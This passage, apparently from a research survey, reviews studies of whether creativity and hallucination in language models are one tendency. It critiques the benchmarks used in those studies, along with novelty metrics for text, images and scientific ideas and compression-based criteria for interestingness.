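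Labels can also become useless through overuse. If a developer made a model write "this is only a guess" before every sentence, the model would never present a false claim as fact. But its claims would be no more accurate, and readers could no longer tell which ones it had good grounds for. The label is informative only if it appears on doubtful claims and not on the others, so something has to identify the doubtful ones.

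Many texts also mix invention with assertion. Bown describes a supermarket app that made up recipes from the contents of a customer's basket. It recommended one of them, an "aromatic water mix" that would have produced chlorine gas, as a refreshing drink. The customer had asked for something new, so the app had permission to invent a recipe. But a recipe also implies that the result is safe to drink, and the app had no permission to make that up.

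*Critical Confabulation* proposes using language models to fill gaps that social and political inequality has left in archives, with narratives that go beyond the documents but remain bound by the evidence. To test this, it hides one event in a timeline taken from unpublished texts and asks a model to supply it. The model's answer can be checked against the hidden event, whereas a real gap in an archive has no known answer. A historian who used such a narrative would have to mark which events come from documents, because readers who know the model was allowed to invent still can't tell which parts it invented.

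### The claim that creativity and hallucination are one tendency

If creative extrapolation and fabrication differ only in whether invention is permitted, a model could in principle invent well when allowed and refrain otherwise. Some researchers think these two abilities conflict. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that the mechanisms behind creative generation necessarily increase the risk of hallucination. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) accepts a link between creativity and hallucination and recommends exploiting it by encouraging creative hallucinations in one phase and assessing and refining them in the next.

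Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Confabulation*, where they argue that hallucinated text has some of the qualities that make human storytelling useful. They trained a classifier to recognise stories on Reddit and used its output, a number between 0 and 1, to measure *narrativity*, or how much a text resembles a story. They then applied the classifier to three collections of dialogue that others had labelled for hallucination.

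| Collection | Who wrote the replies | Mean narrativity, hallucinated | Mean narrativity, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (the hallucinated ones) | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies resembled stories more than the others did in all three collections. But people wrote the FaithDial replies, so that difference is evidence about people, not language models. In HaluEval, the only collection whose hallucinations all come from a model, the gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation. Sui and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the hallucination label from narrativity. Its coefficients imply a 59% chance of the label for a reply with no narrativity and 73% for one with the maximum, so narrativity is a poor guide to whether a reply is false.

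Sui and colleagues found that replies with more narrativity were also more coherent. The correlation is statistically significant but tiny, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.004. A coherent story also need not be creative, and they say that tests with human readers would be needed to show that anyone benefits.

### Layer by layer in small models

He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, measured creativity and hallucination together in four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one determines the next word, but He and colleagues also took answers from the earlier layers. They used trivia questions and real search queries with at least three accepted answers, and sampled 50 answers to each question from each layer. They scored hallucination as the share of wrong answers, and creativity as the number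 of groups left after merging correct answers with similar meanings.

He and colleagues found that both scores rose when they increased the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. Larger models also scored higher on both. The researchers conclude that creativity comes with hallucination.

Temperature can raise or lower invention and fabrication together even if the two have no deeper connection. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives one correct answer a probability of 90%, a second correct answer 2%, and each of four wrong answers 2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises each probability to the power $1/0.6$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The second correct answer then has a probability of about 0.17%, as does each wrong one.

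| | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing the second correct answer in 50 tries | 8% | 64% |
| Share of wrong answers | 0.7% | 8% |

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more likely, whether they are right or wrong. An article in Communications of the ACM adds that randomness need not be the cause of a hallucination. A model that assigns the highest probability to a wrong answer will give it even at a low temperature.

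The comparison between models is harder to interpret because the four differ in Llama generation as well as size. He and colleagues also looked for the layer that best balanced the two scores. It was the 8th of 32 in one model and the 4th of 40 in another, but the 30th in a third, so the pattern is not very regular.

More importantly, their creativity score counts only answers that the dataset already lists as correct. It therefore measures variety in answering known questions, and a new discovery would not raise it. They acknowledge that this definition is narrow and that their results do not cover open-ended questions.

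### Methods that reduce hallucination

If creativity and hallucination were one tendency, reducing hallucination should reduce creativity too. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this, but found that it depends on the method. They tested three:

- *Chain of Verification* (CoVe) has the model draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer them, and revise the draft.
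- *Decoding by Contrasting Layers* (DoLa) subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from a later layer's, which favours words that become more likely in the later layers.
- *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

The researchers tested the method on two benchmarks. In NeoCoder, models solve programming problems while more and more techniques are banned. *Divergent* creativity is the share of techniques in a model's solution that are absent from about 30 human solutions to the same problem. In CS4, models write stories to meet up to 39 constraints, and divergence is measured by how rarely the stories repeat sequences of two to four words. The table shows the change in these scores relative to the same model without the method.

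| Method | NeoCoder | CS4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for the Llama models, about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | Mostly −0.5% to −2.5% | About −8% for Llama 1B, −2% to −3% for the others |
| RAG | −5% to +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

*Convergent* creativity, which requires correct programs or coherent stories that respect the constraints, changed little. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions lead a model to consider more alternatives, and that DoLa may suppress early layers where varied ideas originate. To test this, they looked for layers whose activity predicted divergent solutions, and most were early in the network. When they amplified the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity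 did not fall.

These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off, but most of the changes are small. The divergence scores also don't measure whether novelty is valuable. An unusual technique raises the score under NeoCoder's formula even if the program fails, and a story can avoid repeating phrases without being good.

### "Intelligent" and "defective" hallucinations

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, try to separate good hallucinations from bad ones. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, has 100 tasks in which models propose innovations in ten fields, such as aerospace and neuroscience. Several language models judge each answer, and people check the classifications. An answer is an *intelligent hallucination* if it scores at least 4 out of 5 for both originality and value, and at least 3 for feasibility. It is a *defective hallucination* if it contains factual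 or logical errors or violates scientific principles, and also lacks innovation or practical use, though many answers fit neither definition.

The rates of intelligent and defective hallucinations rise and fall together under some changes but not others. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced both rates in all five models with an adjustable temperature, and adding background facts to the prompt reduced both in all six models tested. But loosening the prompt's restrictions and encouraging innovation made intelligent hallucinations more common in all six models and defective ones less common. For GPT-4o, the intelligent rate rose from 9.6% to 18.6% and the defective rate fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. This is hard to explain if a single tendency causes both kinds of hallucination.

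However, "intelligent hallucination" is an odd name for what the benchmark measures. Yang and colleagues describe such answers as plausible but out of line with reality, yet a correct and original proposal would also qualify, because none of the three thresholds requires an answer to be false or unsupported. The category is closer to "ideas that the judges liked", and an answer limited to 70 tokens (pieces of words) gives a judge little information to assess. Nobody built or tested the inventions, so some of the highly rated ideas may not work.

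Their combined score also depends on how much they value caution. It gives a weight of 0.6 to intelligent hallucinations and 0.4 to answers in neither category, which simplifies to

$$\text{score} = 0.4 + 0.2 \times \text{intelligent rate} - 0.4 \times \text{defective rate}.$$

A model that made no errors and had no original ideas would score 40%. That is higher than GPT-4o-mini's 38.6% and slightly lower than GPT-4o's 41.4%, both under the standard prompt.

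### Whiteboard: scoring both on the same answer

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct test so far, a benchmark called Whiteboard. Each prompt states what is fixed and what the model may invent, and a program scores each answer for both imagination and hallucination. Four of the eight kinds of task show how this works.

| Task | What the prompt fixes | What the model may invent | What counts against it |
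|---|---|---|---|
| Story | A sheet of facts, some constraints and a list of characters | Dialogue, sensory detail, small actions | Unsupported details, contradictions of the sheet |
| Impossible premise | One impossible fact, with everything else normal | Consequences of that fact | Further magic, impossible physics |
| Improvised repair | A goal, a list of tools and safety rules | New combinations of the tools | Tools that are not on the list |
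| Program | The required behaviour, permitted imports and banned techniques | A different algorithm | Invented library functions, a broken output format |

In one story task, a girl called Priya has to help visitors leave a building. The fact sheet says that she remembers left and right by touch and that the marble floor has raised cracks. The constraints rule out repairing her compass or sending in an emergency crew. One model had her feel the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. The model invented this idea, but it relies only on facts from the sheet, and the answer got a top score for imagination with no sign of unsupported detail.

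In another story, Otto identifies coins by weight and has to return a lost pouch to its owner in thick fog. A model wrote that he worked out from the coins' weight which stall they came from, and that the stallholder knew the owner. The sheet supports neither claim, so the program counted both as hallucinations. These claims also solve Otto's problem, so the model in effect got around it by inventing facts.

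Whiteboard covers seven kinds of imagination. For each of them, the program combines simple measurements, such as how rare an idea is in a bank of common answers, into a raw score $I^{\text{raw}}$. It also calculates a *support gate* $g$ between 0 and 1, which measures how well the answer respects what the prompt fixes. From these it produces two further versions of the score:

$$I^{\text{gated}} = g \times I^{\text{raw}}, \qquad I^{\text{resid}} = I^{\text{gated}} - \beta \bar{H},$$

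where $\bar{H}$ is the average hallucination score for that type of task and $\beta$ is a constant chosen in advance. (The program keeps the second result between 0 and 1.)

Tang and colleagues gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models from 18 companies, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. They calculated the rank correlation across models between each of seven kinds of imagination and each of nine kinds of hallucination. A negative correlation means that models with more imagination tended to hallucinate less. Using three versions of each score gave $7 \times 9 \times 3 = 189$ correlations. They kept those that remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests and controlled for general capability and for measurements that both scores use.

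Of the 23 correlations that survived, 22 were negative. The strongest, −0.81, was between drawing good analogies and wrongly treating details of one subject as facts about the other. Imaginative storytelling correlated at −0.66 with unsupported detail. The only positive correlation, +0.27, was close to the significance threshold.

The correlation also appeared within single prompts. On 55 of the 80 prompts, the scores varied enough to compare the models' overall imagination and hallucination. All 55 correlations were negative, 54 of them significantly, with a median of −0.63, so a mixture of easy and hard prompts can't explain the result. The correlation was also stronger with less randomness. In a comparison of 43 models, it was −0.33 at a temperature of 0.85 and −0.72 at zero. Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination counteracts hallucination and is not a by-product of it.

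### How much of this comes from the scoring

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, mainly because the benchmark is designed to give less supported answers lower scores. Suppose two answers are equally unusual, with raw scores of 0.8, but one is fully supported and the other only half supported. Their gated scores are 0.8 and 0.4. The half-supported answer also gets a higher hallucination score, so the gated and hallucination scores move in opposite directions even though the answers are equally unusual.

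The residual version can make this worse. It subtracts part of the hallucination score from the imagination score, and vice versa. Tang and colleagues intended this to remove artificial connections, but if two scores were unrelated and equally variable, subtracting a fifth of each from the other would by itself create a correlation of about −0.38.

The raw version avoids both steps, and six of its correlations survived, all between −0.51 and −0.60. This evidence is better but less stable. When Tang and colleagues left out one company's models at a time, only 17% of these correlations survived in the worst case. They say the raw version supports no claim on its own.

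The 23 surviving correlations cover only ten distinct pairs of scores, nine of them negatively correlated, because many are the same pair in different versions. Tang and colleagues made sure that the two scores in the strongest pairs share no measurements, but the skills they measure can still overlap. A model that keeps to a fact sheet will write well-supported stories and add few unsupported details, so both scores may simply measure how carefully it reads the prompt.

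Across all kinds of imagination and hallucination together, the correlation was −0.41, but it shrank to −0.093 after controlling for general capability, which could therefore explain much of it. Tang and colleagues reply that their measure of capability is close to a measure of imagination, so the control may remove too much, and that the 22 negative correlations between particular kinds of imagination and hallucination survived a similar control. This is a fair defence of those 22 correlations, but it leaves little support for a general claim about imaginative models.

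Two people also rated 6,640 answers for imagination and unsupported content. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the program's, with correlations of about 0.7 on each scale for individual answers. But across models, the correlation between the two scales was only −0.14 in the human ratings, compared with −0.41 in the program's. The 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from −0.37 to +0.11, so the human ratings are compatible with a moderate negative relationship or none. They don't suggest the strong positive relationship we would expect if the one-tendency claim were true.

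The raters also considered whether the setting permitted each unsupported detail. They accepted between 19% and 23% of the details of each type, so Tang and colleagues found no type of hallucination that was especially likely to be acceptable. People can also disagree about what a particular prompt permits. One prompt supposed that footsteps leave glowing marks for a minute. A model suggested that security systems would detect the glow, and the program gave this the worst score for violating logic because the premise did not mention such machines. Yet an ordinary light sensor can detect a glow, so the suggestion looks like a sensible consequence of the premise, not further magic.

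The correlations depend on differences between models, which accounted for only 0.41% of the variation in imagination scores, compared with 74.5% for differences between prompts. Tang and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, so the benchmark can't show how reasoning would change the relationship. Reasoning could help a model detect that it has broken a constraint, or find more unusual ideas. In HIC-Bench, the model built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, had by far the highest rate of intelligent hallucinations (52.6% with the standard prompt) and a defective rate of only 1.2%.

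### Why the studies disagree

The studies use the same words for different things, and this accounts for much of their disagreement.

| Source | What counts as creative | What counts as hallucination | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and Srivastava | Any chance of producing an unseen statement | Any chance of producing a false one | Almost always together, if nothing hints at which are true |
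| Sui and colleagues | Resemblance to a story | Existing labels for unsupported replies | Slightly positive |
| He and colleagues | Variety among correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Positive |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Unusual techniques or unrepeated phrases | Not scored; they applied methods meant to reduce it | Depends on the method |
| Yang and colleagues | Ideas that judges rate as original, valuable and feasible | Errors without innovation or use | Depends on what changes |
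| Tang and colleagues | Novelty that the prompt supports | Content that the prompt does not support | Mostly negative |

Depending on which of these definitions is used, the same outputs can show the more creative model making more errors or fewer. Suppose two models each write 100 answers. The cautious one departs from its training data 10 times, and 8 of those departures are correct. The bold one departs 40 times, and 20 are correct. If creativity means the number of departures, or the number of correct ones, the bold model is more creative and makes more errors (20 against 2). If it means the share of departures that are correct, the cautious model is more creative (80% against 50%) and makes fewer errors. Whiteboard is closer to this last definition, because every prompt asks for invention and the gates lower the score of unsupported inventions.

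The studies also make different comparisons, so both results could be true. He and colleagues changed the temperature of the same model, while Tang and colleagues compared different models on the same prompts. A model might make more errors when a user pushes it towards unusual answers, even if the models that are best at inventing within the rules also break them least.

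## Measuring distance from existing work

Counting a model's departures requires measuring how far its outputs are from existing work. Researchers have built such measures for wording, meaning, pictures and scientific ideas. If fabrications were reliably further from existing work than good departures are, or reliably closer to it, people could use distance to tell the two apart without judging their value.

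### Counting unseen word sequences

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words. The simplest novelty measure for text is the share of its n-grams that don't appear in a reference corpus, ideally the model's training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses n-grams of four to six words, because nearly all shorter sequences occur in the training data and nearly all longer ones don't.

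Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine many lengths in their *Creativity Index*, which measures how little of a text one could assemble from snippets on the web. For a minimum length $L$, let $\mathrm{uniq}(x, L)$ be the share of words in text $x$ that belong to no sequence of $L$ or more words found in the corpus. The index adds up these shares:

$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{L} \mathrm{uniq}(x, L)$$

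*CreativityPrism* (2025) adds the uniqueness values from $L = 5$ to $L = 12$, so the highest possible score is 8. Suppose that a text has 20 words and that the only sequence of five or more words it shares with the web is seven words long. Its uniqueness is 13/20 for $L$ = 5, 6 and 7, and 1 for the five larger values, which gives a score of 6.95.

Lu and colleagues used a corpus of 900 million web documents to compare professional writing with passages that language models had continued from a human opening sentence. The human texts scored 66% higher on average across novels, poems and speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

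But the index only measures wording, so it can't tell a fresh phrase from a garbled one. Take two invented sentences:

- Her apology limped in late, carrying someone else's umbrella.
- Her umbrella limped in someone, carrying late else's apology.

The metaphor suits a grudging apology, while the other sentence puts the same nine words in a senseless order. Each contains five runs of five words. If none of these runs appears in the corpus, which is likely, both sentences score 100% for unseen five-word sequences and the full 8 on the Creativity Index. Lu and colleagues also offer a version that accepts close paraphrases as matches by comparing the meanings of individual words. But this comparison ignores word order, so it treats the two sentences as identical.

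### What professional writers thought of unusual phrases

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers find unusual wording creative. They took 50 passages of fiction from the New Yorker and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 more with similar content. A small follow-up added passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The researchers asked 26 professional writers whether particular expressions made sense on their own, fitted the context and seemed novel. An expression had to meet all three criteria to count as creative.

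Saakyan and colleagues compared the writers' 8,618 ratings with each expression's n-gram novelty, which they measured by how improbable its word sequences were in the models' training data. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that an expression was rated creative. Yet about 91% of the ratings for the most unusual quarter of expressions were not "creative". This is partly because the writers rarely found anything creative, and marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel. But a quarter of the creative expressions also had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was part of a far more unusual phrase, which didn't fit its context.

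In the OLMo models' passages, expressions with more unusual wording were less likely to fit the context. Saakyan and colleagues found no such relationship in the human passages, so a high score for unusual wording can be a sign of poor fit in a model's text but not in a person's.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 whole stories by humans and 100 by language models. They found almost no relationship between the Creativity Index and human ratings of creativity, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Saakyan and colleagues got a somewhat better result when they used the index to predict which of two literary imitations expert writers would prefer. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because someone can prefer a passage without finding it more creative.

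### Adding a score for quality

Padmakumar and colleagues try to exclude nonsense by combining originality, the share of unseen n-grams, with a quality score between 0 and 1. They use the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either number is low:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2 \times \text{originality} \times \text{quality}}{\text{originality} + \text{quality}}$$

If a judge gave the umbrella metaphor 0.9 for quality and its scrambled version 0.1, their novelty scores would be 0.95 and 0.18. The formula now separates them only because the judge rated their quality differently.

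Padmakumar and colleagues used 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. GPT-4o rated the quality of each answer, and its ratings had correlations of 0.53 to 0.62 with human ratings.

| Source of the lines | Quality | Unseen five-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.63 | 35.8% |
| OLMo-7B | 0.39 | 41.3% |
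| OLMo-7B after further training to follow instructions | 0.62 | 70.5% |

OLMo-7B was more original than the human poets when measured by n-grams alone, but its lines were much worse. Raising the temperature made its output steadily more original. The combined score rose at first, then fell once the loss of quality outweighed the gain in originality.

The formula also lets originality make up for poor quality. A text with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.5 scores 0.67, and so does one with the numbers reversed. That may be reasonable for poems, but a half-correct proof in original wording is worth much less than a correct proof with half its phrases copied.

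The result then depends on how well the judge assesses quality, which automatic judges have trouble doing. Tutone and colleagues' AI judge gave every model-written story the top score for creativity, whereas people rated the human and model stories about equally. In Saakyan and colleagues' tests, AI judges had F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, of around 40 for finding expressions that the writers considered novel and below 20 for finding ones that didn't fit.

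### Distance between meanings

A paraphrase can share no long word sequence with its source, so n-gram measures mistake it for something new. *Embeddings* are meant to avoid this. An embedding $\phi$ turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output $y$ as its distance from the most similar document $d$ in the training corpus $C$:

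$$\text{novelty}(y) = \min_{d \in C}\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a close paraphrase has a distance near 0. Davydov and colleagues retrieve the 100 most similar passages, compare them with the output more carefully, and divide the resulting similarity by that of comparable human text.

Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense is trivially novel by this definition, so they keep only correct answers where they can. Even then, in one of their examples the more novel answer looks like the less accurate one. They asked two versions of a small model what happens if you swallow gum. One answered that it is not harmful, which was very close to the training data (a similarity of 4.88). The version with further training warned of a blockage in the digestive system and advised against swallowing gum, which was much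 more novel (a similarity of 0.51). They count both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system.

*The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) also warns that embeddings can confuse a difference in style with a difference in content. Embeddings can also make an important difference look small. "The Jacobian conjecture is true" and "The Jacobian conjecture is false" differ by one word and concern the same topic, so their embeddings are probably close, although 87 years of mathematics separate the two claims. *GENIE* (2026) instead asks questions about a text to identify its features, then compares them with those of a stated population of texts. It reports that existing measures either react to mere rewording or pick up irrelevant properties.

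### The corpus changes the answer

As with Ventura's RASTER, all these scores depend on the works chosen for comparison. Padmakumar and colleagues compared the same human-written lines of poetry with the training data of two model families, and found that 35.8% of the five-word sequences were missing from one and 51.1% from the other. Lu and colleagues have to remove copies and quotations of famous books from their corpus before scoring those books, because otherwise Hemingway's work would score zero.

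The choice of comparison text may reverse a finding. Lu and colleagues report that training on human feedback lowers a model's Creativity Index by 30% on average. Padmakumar and colleagues found that OLMo became more original after similar training. They suggest that the results differ because they compared outputs with the model's own training data, while Lu and colleagues used general web text. Davydov and colleagues also used the training data and found more novelty after further training.

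Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't measure how far a commercial model's output departs from it. They can only compare the output with another collection of texts. Lu and colleagues note that this can inflate the score of a model trained on private texts, since it may be repeating text that isn't in the collection.

### Image scores that count departure as a fault

For images, the usual aim is to match a set of real pictures, so the standard scores treat distance from them as a defect. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID. Researchers feed both real and generated pictures into a network trained to recognise objects, and record its internal features. They summarise the generated set by the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of these features, do the same for the real set ($m_w$, $C_w$), and calculate

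$$d^2 = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

Lower is better, and a program that replayed the reference pictures would score a perfect zero.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(m - m_w)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_w)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the means are equal and the real pictures have a standard deviation of 1, generators with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 both score 0.25, although the first makes pictures that are too alike and the second makes pictures that vary too much. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) therefore proposed replacing the single number with two.

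*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) gives a simpler version. Researchers draw a ball around each real picture in feature space, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. *Precision* is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one of these balls. *Recall* is the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated pictures.

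Precision is close to what Ritchie called typicality, and penalising outputs that lack it makes sense for some purposes. *A Morphology Focused Diffusion Probabilistic Model for Synthesis of Histopathology Images* (2022) uses it for artificial pictures of tissue, which ought to look like real tissue. The new generator had a precision of 26%, and an older one had under 1%. In art, scoring by precision would penalise transformational changes, just as a test of global correlations would. A hand with six fingers could also score well, because it resembles an ordinary hand in most respects and may well fall inside one of the balls. *Position* (2025) reports that every current measure of realism and variety fails many simple sanity checks, so these scores are unreliable even for their intended purpose.

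### Why likelihood is a poor guide

Likelihood under a model of the training data can be an unreliable sign of whether an output is unfamiliar, and so might be new or wrong, although using it avoids having to choose a distance. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that several kinds of image model, trained on photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses, gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to photographs like those. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar pictures are simpler than the training data.

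A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a picture consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 (mid-grey) and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of a picture's density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared numbers. This sum is about 3,072 for a typical picture and 0 for a uniformly mid-grey one, so the grey picture's density is higher by a factor of $e^{1536}$, or about $10^{667}$. Yet a sample would almost never look uniformly grey, because typical pictures vastly outnumber grey ones.

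*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggests that a model that approximates the true distribution well enough would give unfamiliar data low likelihood. The toy example uses the exact distribution and still gives the highest likelihood to a picture nobody would ever see, so better training can't fully solve the problem. Low likelihood also doesn't make a picture an error, because typical pictures have very low likelihood, as does any specific long sequence of coin tosses.

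Likelihood does little better as a novelty score for text. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) scored scientific ideas by *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The scores had little or no correlation with people's ratings of the ideas' novelty.

### Searching the literature for the same idea

For research ideas, the most elaborate checks search for earlier papers and have a language model compare them with the idea. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built one that works as follows:

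1. Collect papers from the Semantic Scholar database, using keywords and passages that resemble the idea.
2. Keep the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's.
3. Have a language model rank these by how far they share the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application, and keep the top ten.
4. Give a language model those ten papers and 15 examples labelled by experts, and ask whether the idea is new.

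An idea counts as new if it differs from all ten papers in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them to a new field. On 32 test ideas, the checker agreed with the experts 81% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59, compared with 0.64 between the two experts in one round of labelling and 0.68 in another. This is a good result, but the same two people labelled both the examples and the test ideas, which probably raised the checker's agreement with them.

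The checker is very sensitive to which papers it finds. On 58 ideas known not to be new, it gave the right answer 90% of the time. When Shahid and colleagues ranked papers by general relevance in step 3, this fell to 14%, even though on average eight of the ten papers were the same. Missing a paper or two can evidently make an old idea look new. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) cautions against reading the 90% as overall accuracy, because none of the 58 ideas was new, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

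Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, got much worse results on a larger test. They used ideas from a language model and submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR that reviewers had agreed were original or had agreed were not. They asked six models which of two ideas was more novel, or whether a single idea was novel enough for a leading conference. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 56% of the pairs that included a generated idea when they deleted a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. At least one of two opposite verdicts must be wrong, whether or not the reviewers were right.

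Adding related papers improved some models' results, by at most 16 percentage points, but led others to make errors. One model first rated a combination of two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had, but after it was given papers that presented each concept separately, it rated the idea as just a direct combination of existing ingredients. Shahid and colleagues' checker did worse than the cheapest simple prompt.

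Human experts also disagree a great deal. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) analysed 98 ideas that several experts had rated for novelty from 1 to 10. Two experts gave the same score only 19.6% of the time, and came within one point 49.1% of the time. The paper's automatic score had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the experts' average, which it describes as comparable to the agreement between pairs of experts. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reached 0.39 on the same ideas, though its designers had also used them to choose their settings. A better method could still exceed these correlations, because an average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating. It could therefore agree with the average more closely than two experts agree with each other.

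Experts' novelty ratings may also reflect a paper's overall quality. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, examined ICLR papers that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty. The high-novelty papers were nearly always accepted and the low-novelty ones rejected. RAG-Novelty, a system that uses retrieved papers to rate new ones, correlated with the reviewers' novelty scores at 0.69. But the correlation was still 0.68 when the system was given summaries of papers retrieved for a different submission, and it disappeared among accepted papers alone, so the system's ratings apparently tracked quality rather than novelty. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, offer a benchmark of 1,381 ideas for testing such systems. Its labels come from the same kind of reviewer ratings, so it may have the same problem.

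Liu and Zhai's alternative needs no ratings. They change the set of earlier papers and check whether a paper's novelty score moves in the right direction. For example, the score should fall if they add a copy of the paper. A simple measure, the embedding distance to the nearest earlier paper, passed this test every time with an exact copy and 99% of the time with a paraphrased one. RAG-Novelty passed only 28% of the time with an exact copy. When Liu and Zhai scattered a quarter of a paper's claims across different earlier papers, the embedding measure's pass rate fell to 66%. They also found 197 cases in which a reviewer had named an earlier work that undermined a submission's novelty. Adding that work lowered the embedding measure's score in only 25% of these cases, because the score changes only if the added work is the nearest one.

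OpenNovelty, a system that cites evidence for its verdicts, did better. It correctly attributed all the exact copies and 76% to 78% of the papers with scattered claims, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. Even correct attribution doesn't establish whether a paper contributes anything, because assembling known claims into a coherent whole can itself be a contribution, as Liu and Zhai point out.

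### What a distance can establish

A search can prove that an output is not new by finding the same thing in the corpus. If it finds nothing, the output is new relative to that corpus, provided the search could recognise a match in different words. Someone may still have come up with it before, which is one reason people dispute who made a discovery first.

Whether newness is good or bad depends on the kind of claim. A reference should match a record of an existing paper, so any real distance from every record is evidence of fabrication. A counterexample to an open conjecture should have no match, because a known counterexample would already have settled the conjecture. A rule that rejected distant outputs would catch the fabricated references in PNAS but also throw out Alpöge's map, and a rule that favoured distant outputs would accept both.

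Distance from existing work also can't separate right from wrong among claims that are supposed to be new. If Alpöge had mistyped one coefficient, the resulting map would have been almost identical to the correct one and just as absent from the literature. But its determinant would probably no longer have been constant, in which case the map would not have been a counterexample.

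## Criteria based on learnable structure instead of value

An output's distance from existing work doesn't show whether it is good, and the value condition requires a judge who can already recognize good outputs. Some theorists have tried to avoid both problems by asking whether an output contains a new pattern that an observer can learn. This criterion excludes random characters, which are new but have no pattern, and copied text, whose pattern isn't new.

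### Why surprise alone fails

Surprise is an obvious measure that needs no judge. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that learned to predict its observations and earned a reward in proportion to its errors, on the assumption that a large error marks a place where there is something to learn. But some errors come from randomness. A program watching television static can never predict the next picture, so it keeps earning rewards. A coin toss would attract it too, as *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) notes. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the problem with a television in a virtual maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. The paper points out that even an agent with a perfect model of its surroundings would seek out the most random events.

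Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, therefore rewards improvement instead of error. Suppose that an observer stores everything it has seen, $h$, and that $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits this takes with the compression program $p$. If learning replaces $p_{\text{old}}$ with $p_{\text{new}}$, the *compression progress* is

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h).$$

Both programs have to compress the same data, since otherwise a run of easy data could look like learning. In continuous form, the interestingness of data $D$ to an observer $O$ at time $t$ is

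$$I(D, O(t)) \propto \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t},$$

where $B$ is how compressible the data are for that observer.

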